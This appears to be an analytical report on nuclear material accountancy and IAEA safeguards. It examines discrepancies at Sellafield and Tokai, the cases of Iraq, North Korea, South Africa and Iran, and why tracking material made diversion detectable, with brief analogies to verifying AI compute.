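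Two of the three largest losses fell in years when a reprocessing plant closed (THORP in 2018/19 and the older Magnox plant in 2022/23). The Magnox plant ran for only a few months of 2022/23, so errors in measuring that year's production probably do not explain a 25 kg difference. A revised estimate of old hold-up or waste seems more likely, but the published tables do not break the figure down by plant.

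If hold-up is the cause, some of the plutonium should reappear as workers clean out the equipment. In November 2025 ONR inspected the Magnox plant, partly because its accounts had switched from showing losses to showing gains. ONR's *Sellafield* (2026) says the regulator expected clean-out to recover material previously attributed to hold-up. The inspectors rated the plant satisfactory overall, but found that staff had stopped assessing the differences quantitatively just as this pattern changed. They told the company either to resume statistical analysis or to show that it could manage without it.

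Some discrepancies are explained quickly. In 2024/25 the uranium plants at Capenhurst showed an apparent loss of 5.6 tonnes. ONR says that the figure for one plant was larger than measurement error should produce, and that an investigation then accounted for all the material. The plant's operating procedures had caused the discrepancy, and the company has since tightened them.

### How the discrepancies compare with sigma

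The IAEA's standard sigma MUF for a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1% of the plutonium handled. By early 2006, THORP had reprocessed about 5,700 tonnes of fuel in roughly 11 years of operation, or 520 tonnes a year. If that fuel contained as much plutonium as the leaked liquid, the plant handled about 3.8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and its sigma MUF would be 38 kg.

By this rough measure, the leak was a little over four sigma. An annual test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have had a more than 99% chance of detecting it, so limited statistical power explains little of the delay in 2005.

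The 29.6 kg difference in 2003/04 was less than one sigma, and the differences of about 38 kg in 2016/17 and 2018/19 were about one sigma if the plant still handled as much plutonium. But under the IAEA's current measurement targets, sigma would be nearer 0.3%, or about 12 kg, before allowing for waste and hold-up. A difference of 38 kg would then be about three sigma and deserve an investigation. Whether Sellafield's worst years were ordinary therefore depends largely on how much uncertainty in its waste and hold-up the regulator will accept.

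The Japan Times reported that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium since 1977. If one systematic error had lasted the whole time, sigma at 1% would be 69 kg. The original difference of 206 kg was about three times that, and the corrected difference of 59 kg is less than one sigma. If the errors had been independent from year to year, sigma would be only about 14 kg, and even the corrected difference would look suspicious. The comparison is rough because the 1% standard does not cover errors in the power stations' calculations.

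The hold-up at the Tokai fuel plant is harder to explain as measurement error. The standard sigma for plutonium fabrication is 0.5% of throughput. Even if all 6.9 tonnes had passed through the fuel plant, sigma would have been 35 kg, half the amount in the glove boxes. Theoretical values of sigma can be much too low when nobody has measured the material left in the equipment.

Independent measurements did most to resolve these cases. At Tokai, recalculation explained 29 kg of the shipper/receiver difference, and new measurements of waste and cladding explained 118 kg. At THORP, checking the arithmetic confirmed the problem, but no one was convinced until a camera confirmed it too.

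This record cannot show how often accountancy would catch a diversion. Nobody has found one at these plants, which could mean that none took place or that one went undetected. The THORP leak comes closest to a blind test, because a known amount of plutonium left the process without anyone expecting it. But it was a single case, the loss was very large, and nobody was falsifying records to hide it.

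### Rokkasho

Japan designed its much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho with these problems in mind. The plant could separate up to eight tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Japan's Misguided Plutonium Policy*. The IAEA and Japan planned the safeguards while the plant was being designed and built, which let them install instruments in places that would later be too radioactive to enter.

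Sensors in the tanks continuously record the solution's level, density and temperature, and inspectors receive the data. Software can then compare what leaves one tank with what arrives in the next. THORP's control system held similar records, but operators did not routinely look at them. The records showed a growing gap between the amount of liquid sent to the measuring tank and the amount received. Burrows and colleagues think the gap would have become noticeable only once the leak was large. Even so, automatic comparison could have saved the weeks that staff spent completing the campaign accounts and doubting the results.

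Rokkasho also has an on-site laboratory where IAEA and Japanese inspectors analyse samples, so they do not have to ship most of them to Austria and wait. The results feed into near-real-time accounts, which should reveal sudden losses sooner but, as in the earlier example, would not reveal slow, steady ones.

The design of Rokkasho's safeguards has not yet been tested by a full year of commercial production. The plant processed some spent fuel in tests that began in 2006, but in August 2024 its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed completion for the 27th time, to the financial year ending in March 2027. Japan recovered no plutonium from reprocessing in 2025, according to JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association.

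## What accounts revealed and missed in Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Iran

Nobody seriously suspected the operators at Tokai and Sellafield of stealing plutonium, but Iraq, North Korea and South Africa all had secret weapons programmes. The IAEA believes Iran once had one too, which Iran denies. Iraq's declared accounts balanced while it tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. Laboratory analysis contradicted North Korea's first declaration within months. South Africa's declaration held up under a long check. In Iran, inspectors found traces of undeclared uranium at abandoned sites, and since June 2025 they have been unable to check a declared stock large enough for about ten bombs.

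### Iraq: a secret programme beside a balanced account

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and two declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, that ran on highly enriched uranium. Inspectors visited about twice a year. The press had speculated about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information. On 27 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the agency announced that its inspectors had accounted for all the safeguarded material, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1990).

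The announcement was probably correct. After the war the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and when they returned to Tuwaitha in May 1991 the reactor fuel appeared to be intact. During the second inspection, Iraqi staff removed material even after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved, and photographs strengthened the suspicion that the material came from a secret enrichment effort. The IAEA team concluded that Iraq had been pursuing electromagnetic isotope separation, in which magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply.

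Iraq had its own source of uranium for enrichment, outside safeguards. A 2003 IAEA report, reprinted by the British disarmament group the Acronym Institute, found that Iraq had concentrated uranium from its own ore. That uranium never entered the accounts, so no material balance could have shown it missing. Iraq expected its enrichment programme to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

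Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that part of Iraq's secret programme occupied buildings that routine inspectors had no right to enter, next to declared facilities. Australia's representative told the IAEA's Board of Governors in 1991 that Iraq had also secretly produced and separated plutonium inside safeguarded facilities. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a later IAEA report that put the total at about five grams, from three campaigns in shielded laboratories at Tuwaitha. Five grams is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, but making it gave Iraqi chemists practice in a process they would have needed for a bomb.

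Iraq eventually planned to take safeguarded material. After invading Kuwait, it began what the Institute for Science and International Security calls a "crash program" to turn its reactor fuel into a weapon. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says Iraq later admitted to UN inspectors that it had planned to divert all its highly enriched uranium after the routine November inspection. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Iraq aimed to build one or two weapons and could not have finished before 1991.

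The November announcement could not have revealed a diversion in December, and if inspectors had kept to two visits a year, they would not have checked the fuel again until about May 1991. That gap of about six months was longer than the IAEA's conversion times for both fresh and irradiated fuel, although Iraq would probably have needed more time than a well-prepared state. Its fresh fuel contained only 11.3 kg of uranium-235, by the IAEA's figures, which is less than half a significant quantity, and Iraq planned to enrich the uranium further before using it. The war began in January 1991, and the fuel was never diverted.

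Inspectors uncovered the programme because Iraq's defeat allowed them to search the country. In September and October 1991 they found a large and very useful cache of documents, and Iraq revealed more after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995.

### North Korea: plutonium of the wrong age

North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992. The declaration said North Korea had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. The IAEA had no earlier inventory to compare this with, so it could not check the claim through ordinary bookkeeping. Inspectors instead took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon.

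Separated plutonium contains a kind of clock. With its 14-year half-life, plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, a different element that reprocessing removes. The americium therefore starts again from roughly zero at each separation and builds up afterwards. If t is the number of years since the separation, then approximately:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single separation in 1990 should all have given the same age, but the IAEA's results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

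The waste provided a second check. The mix of plutonium isotopes in fuel depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and chemical separation does not change it. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should therefore have the same mix. The North Korean samples didn't, so there was plutonium, waste or both that inspectors had not seen.

Baker treats this as an exception, since comprehensive agreements rarely exposed what a state had left out of its declaration. But the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because the ratios are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites near Yongbyon where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste. American satellite photographs had helped identify the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

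North Korea suspended that withdrawal, but in 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors record which rod came from which position. Measurements of selected rods could have shown whether the core was the original one or a replacement, and so how much fuel North Korea might already have reprocessed. Mixing the rods destroyed most of that evidence. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear explosive in 2006.

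### South Africa: rebuilding an enrichment plant's history

South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991 and concluded a safeguards agreement that September. It had been enriching uranium outside comprehensive safeguards for years, so the IAEA had to work out whether South Africa's opening declaration included everything the country had made. The agency's General Conference asked for a report on the declaration's correctness and completeness, according to a 2002 IAEA brochure.

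An enrichment plant leaves more evidence than a small laboratory. It divides its feed into an enriched product and a much larger quantity of depleted waste, called tails, and all the uranium-235 has to end up in one or the other. If F is the weight of the feed and P the weight of the product, then:

F × (feed enrichment − tails enrichment) = P × (product enrichment − tails enrichment)

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium into a 90% product. If its tails contain 0.30% uranium-235, it made about 458 kg of product, but if they contain 0.35%, it made only about 403 kg. The 55 kg difference contains about two significant quantities of uranium-235. A state that wanted to hide that much could declare the lower figure and say the plant had run inefficiently. To test such a claim, inspectors need to measure the tails and compare the result with old operating records. A plant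 that has run for years may have thousands of records and many cylinders.

In March 1993, while the IAEA was still examining South Africa's nuclear history, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. He also gave inspectors wider access to former weapons sites and staff. The IAEA eventually judged that the declared stock of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced, allowing for uncertainty in the old data.

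The material account had not revealed the weapons, because it listed uranium and did not have to show that some of it had once been in bombs. The case is encouraging about how much inspectors can reconstruct when a government helps them, but a government that had kept a few weapons would have had good reason to hide or destroy its records. Even with full cooperation, nobody could rule out an error of some kilograms when reconstructing a plant's entire history.

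### What the IAEA changed after Iraq

The negotiators of the 1972 model agreement had left the search for secret plants largely to others. Baker collects several explanations from experts: negotiators thought that intelligence agencies would find such plants and report them, that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, that governments would not accept wide-ranging inspections, and that the IAEA had no good way of finding secret plants. Iraq undermined the first two assumptions. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review planned to take two years, which separated measures that existing agreements already allowed from those that needed new legal authority.

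Environmental sampling was the most important addition in the first group. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which look for uranium or plutonium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Mass spectrometers can then measure the isotopes in individual particles, whereas an average over the whole cloth could hide one highly enriched particle among thousands of natural ones. Such particles are very hard to contain in plants that handle uranium as gas or powder, and cleaning rarely removes all of them.

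The method is better than a material balance at revealing undeclared activity but worse at measuring quantities. A particle doesn't show whether a plant processed one kilogram or one tonne, and it may have arrived on second-hand equipment. The method also helps only if inspectors can get to the right place.

The IAEA also began asking for design information earlier. The old rule normally required a state to provide it no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a plant, when construction might be almost finished. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the state decides to build the plant.

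The measures that needed new authority went into the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, all the buildings on a nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can normally visit declared places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request without delay by other means, such as access to a neighbouring location.

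This is still well short of a right to search anywhere. Baker argues that the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for finding secret facilities and needs tips from national intelligence agencies. The protocol gives it a way to follow up those tips. Each state must also accept the protocol separately. By September 2002, 64 states had signed one, but only 27 had brought it into force or were applying it provisionally.

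### Iran: old particles and missing metal

Iran voluntarily applied an Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021. During the second period, the IAEA asked about four places that Iran had never declared. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in 2019 and at Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and found particles of processed uranium at all three, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They did not return to the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004.

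The IAEA believes Varamin was a pilot plant that processed ore and converted uranium between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of its buildings in 2004, but uranium particles were still there 16 years later. The particles at Turquzabad, a storage yard in Tehran, included slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. The work at Varamin cannot explain these particles, so at least some of the contamination at Turquzabad must have had another source. Satellite images showed people scraping the ground at Turquzabad from November 2018, before inspectors arrived. The IAEA thinks some containers had been taken away intact to an unknown destination.

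Iran rejects all this. Its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that Varamin was a sodium sulphate works, that Turquzabad was an ordinary industrial area and that saboteurs probably planted the uranium. Iran offered to provide more evidence of sabotage later. It also complains that the IAEA relied on forged documents from Israel. This complaint matters most for claims about what Iran intended to do at these sites, which rely heavily on documents and photographs. It matters less for the uranium particles, which IAEA inspectors collected themselves.

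The remaining dispute is about ordinary accountancy. Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran carried out undeclared experiments in making uranium metal. Iran declared the resulting waste in 2003 and 2004 and later sent it to a conversion plant at Isfahan, where workers dissolved it together with some uranium metal. In March 2022 inspectors verified the dissolution of what Iran had declared as 302.7 kg of natural uranium, but their own measurement differed from that figure.

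In February 2024 Iran corrected the reports for the Isfahan plant, and the IAEA considered that discrepancy resolved. But the correction meant the laboratory had shipped less uranium than Iran had said, which left a gap in the laboratory's balance. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that measurement error could not explain the gap. Iran replied that the evaluation was wrong, and later argued that there could be no imbalance because the material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. The seals provide evidence about what happened after 2003, but they cannot show that Iran described the contents correctly when inspectors attached them.

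Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) report in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the laboratory made about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, and that the IAEA thinks workers at Lavisan-Shian used some of it to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. The IAEA cannot tell whether the rest is still missing, was used in other experiments or was mixed with declared material.

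Ten kilograms of natural uranium is a thousandth of a significant quantity, but it mattered as evidence about Iran's past. The dissolved waste showed that a figure left uncorrected for almost two decades was false, and other information then suggested what the missing metal had been for.

In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that three of the four locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that the agency found no credible indications that such a programme was still running. On 12 June the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. It also stated, in the wording of paragraph 19 of the model agreement, that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

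### Iran: a declared stock that nobody can check

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. This report takes the main events since then from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

| Date | Event |
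|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, later joined by the United States, attacks nuclear sites; the IAEA stops inspecting and withdraws its staff |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board passes a new resolution, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
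| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran again |
| June 2026 | Iran and the United States sign a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi says inspections will go ahead |
| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports that it still has no access to the bombed sites |

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock, for 13 June 2025, includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, all in the form of uranium hexafluoride. This uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the remaining 8 kg is the IAEA's estimate of recent production. Iran also had about 6 tonnes of uranium enriched up to 5%, which contains at most another four significant quantities.

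The IAEA has a good book inventory but no physical inventory to compare it with, so it cannot calculate material unaccounted for. The IAEA says it has also lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared material at the damaged facilities. Inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months.

The IAEA knows that Iran stored some of the uranium enriched to 60% in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 it reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around an entrance, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying, if anything. Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to the stock. It could be buried under rubble, still in its original containers, or somewhere else.

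Even if inspectors return, they may struggle to close the account. One significant quantity is less than a tenth of the uranium-235 in the 60% stock, so they would have to account for more than 90% of it to rule out the diversion of enough for a bomb. If all the cylinders are intact, inspectors can weigh and measure them. If explosions broke some open, the hexafluoride will have reacted with moisture in the air and left uranium compounds on walls and rubble, where measurements are much less accurate. Iran could then attribute a shortfall to the bombing, truthfully or not.

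Iran might also be able to enrich the uranium further at a new plant at Isfahan, which it declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started, and they have never seen it. In November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network. Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in 2021, so the IAEA had not received the early design information that would have shown what Iran was building.

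Inspectors also do not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because they have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and test them. The IAEA (2025) had already concluded that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production. This gap predates the war and makes the later gap worse, because a small hidden plant could enrich uranium from 60% to weapons grade with relatively little extra work.

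Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. After two bombing campaigns, a government has an understandable reason not to reveal where valuable material is, but that does not fully explain the limits on inspections. Ten declared facilities outside Bushehr, the site of Iran's nuclear power plant, had escaped damage in June 2025, yet according to the IAEA's June 2026 report, inspectors had recently had access only to Bushehr. They were still limited to it in the autumn. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the United States, Britain, France and Germany said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites.

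This means that the IAEA can no longer provide evidence either way about the most sensitive nuclear material in Iran, but it does not show that Iran has diverted anything.

### How well has the system done?

In a review written before the attacks on Iran, Baker judges the IAEA's record to be fairly good. No state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although seven non-nuclear-weapon members pursued them. Under comprehensive agreements alone, the IAEA repeatedly missed secret facilities, in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Agreements with an Additional Protocol have had no known major failure, but Baker calls them nearly untested. Baker also knows of no attempt by a state to take a significant quantity out of a plant covered by a comprehensive agreement.

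The first claim depends on whether North Korea's contested withdrawal in 2003 was valid, because the country tested its first weapon three years later. Either way, inspectors had given about a decade's warning that its plutonium declaration was false. That was early enough, but the diplomacy that followed did not stop the programme.

The claim about diversion seems literally correct for Iraq, since Iraq's fuel was still there in May 1991 and a plan is arguably not an attempt. But Iraq had decided to take the fuel and had timed the removal around the inspections. The war probably did more to prevent the removal than fear of detection did. The absence of known diversions is therefore weaker evidence of deterrence than it first appears.

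The IAEA now dates Iran's main programme of undeclared work to the early 2000s or before, and Iran did not begin applying an Additional Protocol until December 2003. These dates also complicate Baker's account of the protocol's one serious test, in which Iran carried out undeclared activities while applying a protocol and the IAEA then discovered them. The protocol did let inspectors take the samples that exposed this work, but more than 15 years after it was done. It was less effective against concealment while it was being applied, because Iran was storing nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, more than two years into its second period of applying the protocol.

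The backlog that Baker noted has barely changed. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished assessing 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement for undeclared material. For 2025, the number was 63 of 138, according to the European Union's figures.

Since June 2025, nobody has been able to confirm that Baker's claim about diversion still holds in Iran. The accounts established how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran had, to within a few kilograms, and the IAEA promptly reported its loss of access. But if some of that uranium has gone to a secret plant, the missed monthly inspections were the most likely to have revealed it.

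## Why accounting for material made diversion detectable

Six properties of nuclear material help inspectors notice when some is missing. Every nuclear bomb needs it. Its mass does not disappear during processing. Inspectors can measure its isotopes for themselves, and the isotopes preserve some of its history. It enters the accounts at a defined point. Only a few kinds of plant can make it usable in a weapon. Once it is usable, a state still needs days to months to turn it into weapon parts. Experience in actual plants and states supports some of these properties much better than others.

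### Every bomb needs the material

Much of the reasoning comes from the West German nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe. Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele (1968), in *On Modern Safeguard in the Field of Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy*, considered it "virtually impossible" to detect weapons factories, so they proposed watching the fissionable material instead. If all of it stayed in civil use, nobody could make a weapon from it, and inspectors would not have to find the factories.

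Iraq's 1990 plan to take its safeguarded reactor fuel supports this argument, because its own enrichment effort was still years from producing enough uranium. But the argument holds only if the accounts cover every source of material, and they did not cover Iraq's own ore.

### Mass does not disappear

Dissolving, heating or enriching uranium does not change the number of uranium atoms. An inspector who measures everything that enters and leaves a plant therefore doesn't need to know what happens inside. This works only if the walls and doors stop material from leaving unmeasured. Gmelin and colleagues wrote that such containment provides "a kind of conservation of mass flow", which lets inspectors measure at a few strategic points instead of following the material everywhere.

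The leak at THORP is the best evidence for this property, because the material on the floor left a gap in the accounts.

Accounting can reveal missing material only if the measurements are precise enough to show the gap. The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1967, at West Valley in New York State. Ten inspectors took part while the plant processed ten tons of spent fuel, and less than 0.3% of the material was unaccounted for, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3% of the annual output would be 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

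The Karlsruhe researchers wanted a rule that a plant's balance must close to within a certain percentage at a stated level of confidence, such as 2% at 95% confidence. At the same eight-tonne plant, 2% would be 160 kg of plutonium.

They also recognised that measuring flows reveals little about material that stays where it is, so they wanted measurement points close enough together to keep the hold-up between them small and constant. In the glove boxes at Tokai, however, the hold-up was large and kept growing.

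### Isotopes can contradict a declaration

Radioactive isotopes decay at fixed rates, so inspectors can measure samples to check a state's account of its past without relying on the state's own figures. The clearest examples are plutonium samples from North Korea and uranium particles from Iran, although inspectors could not tell from either how much material was missing.

Gmelin and colleagues wanted inspectors to measure plutonium when a reprocessing plant dissolved the spent fuel. They called calculating it from the reactor's power output a "dead end road". To calculate it to within 1 or 2%, inspectors would need almost every operating detail of the reactor, including how power varied across the core and how the operator moved the control rods.

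They were right that measurement is better evidence than calculation, but they dismissed the calculations too quickly. At both Tokai and THORP, the plant's measurements could not reveal the gap on their own. It showed up as a difference between those measurements and the shippers' figures, which for spent fuel are calculations. Both sets of figures were imperfect, but comparing them worked because they came from separate sources.

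### Where the account starts, and where inspectors concentrate

An account needs an opening balance, and the operator must explain every decrease after that. Governments chose to start the full procedures after ore processing, partly for commercial reasons. Fischer records that uranium exporters got concentrated ore exempted from inspection. Nothing physically stops a state from purifying undeclared ore in a secret plant, so this is the weakest of the six properties.

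The small number of enrichment and reprocessing plants helps more, because a state that diverts reactor fuel still needs one of them to make a weapon. Under paragraph 6 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, inspectors are therefore meant to concentrate on the stages involving material that could readily be made into a weapon, and to do as little as possible elsewhere.

This approach directs inspectors to countries with large nuclear industries, whether or not those countries want a bomb. *Controlling the Bomb*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that inspectors repeatedly visited Germany and Japan but went to Iraq relatively rarely. The complaint was fair about Iraq, where the danger came from plants the government had not declared. A secret enrichment plant can also be small if the uranium it starts with is already highly enriched, as in Iran.

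### Time to react

Detecting a diversion is useful only if other governments can still respond. The IAEA's conversion times, which estimate how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components, leave some chance to respond if the material is low-enriched uranium or spent fuel, but very little if it is separated plutonium.

In practice, the inspections in Iraq and the accounts at THORP were both too slow to give warning within the conversion times. The longest useful warning came in North Korea, more because a weapons programme takes years than because of the time needed to convert plutonium into metal.

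### Two meanings of "consumable"

Nuclear accounts are informative about weapons because each bomb needs its own supply of nuclear material. The success of nuclear accounting is often explained by saying that the material is consumable, but that can also mean that a reactor uses the material up, which makes the accounts harder to keep.

A reactor consumes some of its uranium and produces plutonium, so the operator has to calculate both amounts and enter them in the accounts. A state could also keep material and claim that it had been consumed. Under paragraph 11 of the IAEA's model agreement, safeguards end when the agency determines that material has been consumed, has become too dilute to be useful, or is practically irrecoverable, so the state can't write off material on its own.

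Fuel consumption helps inspectors because a power reactor regularly needs fresh fuel, and they can check each delivery. But a bomb doesn't need refuelling, and plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that diverted enough plutonium once could keep a weapon made from it for decades.

A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and material in one bomb cannot also be in another. Ten bombs of the same design therefore need ten times as much material as one, so inspectors can turn a missing quantity into a rough limit on the number of bombs. The exact limit depends on how much material each bomb is assumed to need, which is disputed. If 80 kg of plutonium were missing, the IAEA's value of 8 kg per bomb would imply ten bombs, the US Department of Energy's 4 kg would imply 20, and the 1 kg that Cochran and Paine proposed would imply 80.

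A bomb's nuclear material is used up only if the bomb explodes. South Africa still had the uranium after dismantling its six weapons, so inspectors could compare the amount with the output of its enrichment plant.

Equipment differs from material because the same lathe can shape parts for one bomb or for a hundred. Inspectors can infer from a count of missing centrifuges how fast a state could enrich uranium, but not how much it has enriched. AI chips are more like centrifuges than nuclear material in this respect. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster may serve permitted research and military programmes, and that better algorithms change what a given amount of computation can achieve.

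### Why negotiators chose to follow the material

Physics made material accountancy possible, but governments also chose it to protect their industries. The IAEA's older rules covered plants and equipment as well as nuclear material. Ungerer (1971), who represented West Germany at the international organisations in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards* that industrial states without nuclear weapons feared wider inspections under the new treaty would put them at a disadvantage. The weapon states were not obliged to accept inspections, so their companies might keep secrets that German and Japanese companies had to reveal.

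The Karlsruhe researchers estimated how much interference by inspectors could cost. If the cost of making fuel rose from $100 to $130 per kilogram, fuel costs would rise by a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. That would add $21 million over the 30-year life of a large fast breeder reactor, and might decide which company won the order. The researchers thought inspectors would learn few secrets by visiting a reactor, but could learn many at a fuel fabrication, reprocessing or enrichment plant. Inspectors could stay out of most of the plant if they measured material only at strategic points, such as entrances, exits and the tank where fuel dissolves.

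The Soviet Union, by contrast, worried about West Germany's nuclear potential and successfully opposed leaving inspections in Western Europe to Euratom alone (Fischer 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*).

States with these interests negotiated the model agreement in the IAEA's Safeguards Committee between June 1970 and March 1971. Fischer writes that the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe generally pressed for extensive access. The Euratom countries succeeded in limiting safeguards to nuclear material and routine inspections to strategic points. Japan proposed that the IAEA check only whether a state was carrying out its controls, not whether the resulting figures were correct. The proposal failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union secured the IAEA's right to make independent measurements. This was probably the most important decision of the negotiations,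 because without it a state could largely have certified its own accounts.

West Germany and Japan had a strong bargaining position. By March 1971, 63 states without nuclear weapons had ratified the treaty, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971), but Japan and five Euratom countries, including West Germany, would not ratify until they knew exactly what inspections they would face. After the committee finished, the Euratom countries proposed that the IAEA only spot-check Euratom's work. The IAEA refused but agreed to special arrangements to avoid duplicating Euratom's inspections, and later gave Japan similar terms. IAEA negotiators said the reasons were purely technical and organisational, but Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction" and says the arrangements were needed to get West Germany and Japan into the treaty.

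Conservation of mass made the compromise workable, because inspectors could check a plant's material totals without studying its processes. But the compromise also kept routine inspectors out of the neighbouring buildings where Iraq hid part of its programme. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, whose essay appeared alongside Ungerer's, would probably have accepted that restriction. He thought safeguards should "detect and thereby deter", and should not resemble international spying.

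### The case for other causes

A reader could accept all this and still think the accounts mattered less than seals, intelligence, export controls and a general lack of interest in building bombs.

The Karlsruhe researchers put containment first, measurement of flows second and stocktaking third, arguing that perfectly tight containment would make the other two unnecessary. The model agreement reversed this order by making accountancy fundamental. The Karlsruhe order seems better suited to a large reprocessing plant, where measurement error can hide many bombs' worth of plutonium. But a seal can only keep an already established figure valid, as the dispute over Iran's laboratory waste showed.

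Material accounts cannot reveal secret plants, and intelligence is the main way to find them. Accounts and intelligence can also reinforce each other, as plutonium samples and American satellite photographs did in North Korea.

Export controls depend on the accounts, so the two are harder to separate. In 1974, supplier countries adopted a "trigger list" of items they would export only if the IAEA safeguarded the resulting nuclear material (United Nations, 2000). In *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, Elliott and Lodal told the US secretary of state about later talks in London, where seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union and Japan, discussed common conditions. These controls made a secret plant harder to build, but a state could still buy a plant openly, and the accounts made that plant harder to misuse.

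The most serious challenge to crediting inspections is that states choose whether to join the treaty. A government that never wanted a bomb has little reason to stay out, so members might build fewer bombs than non-members even if inspections had no effect. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the American think tank CSIS, discusses 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

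The same analysis gives most weight to a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compared treaty members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. In a given year, non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14% for members. If those rates stayed constant, about 75% of non-members and 20% of members would pursue a weapon within 20 years. However, governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so the researchers could not fully match countries on that interest.

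Harvard's Belfer Center notes that many states were considering nuclear weapons, or at least the ability to build them, before the treaty, so demand was not low everywhere. But even a perfect estimate of the treaty's effect would not isolate the effect of material accounting, because members also gained access to civil technology and faced pressure from allies.

### What evidence could separate them

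People mean different things by "effective" safeguards. NTI's *What is safeguards effectiveness* distinguishes between how many states acquire weapons, how well the IAEA detects violations, and how well governments respond. The IAEA detected North Korea's violations, but governments' response failed. Judging safeguards only by the number of nuclear-armed states would make this case look like a complete failure.

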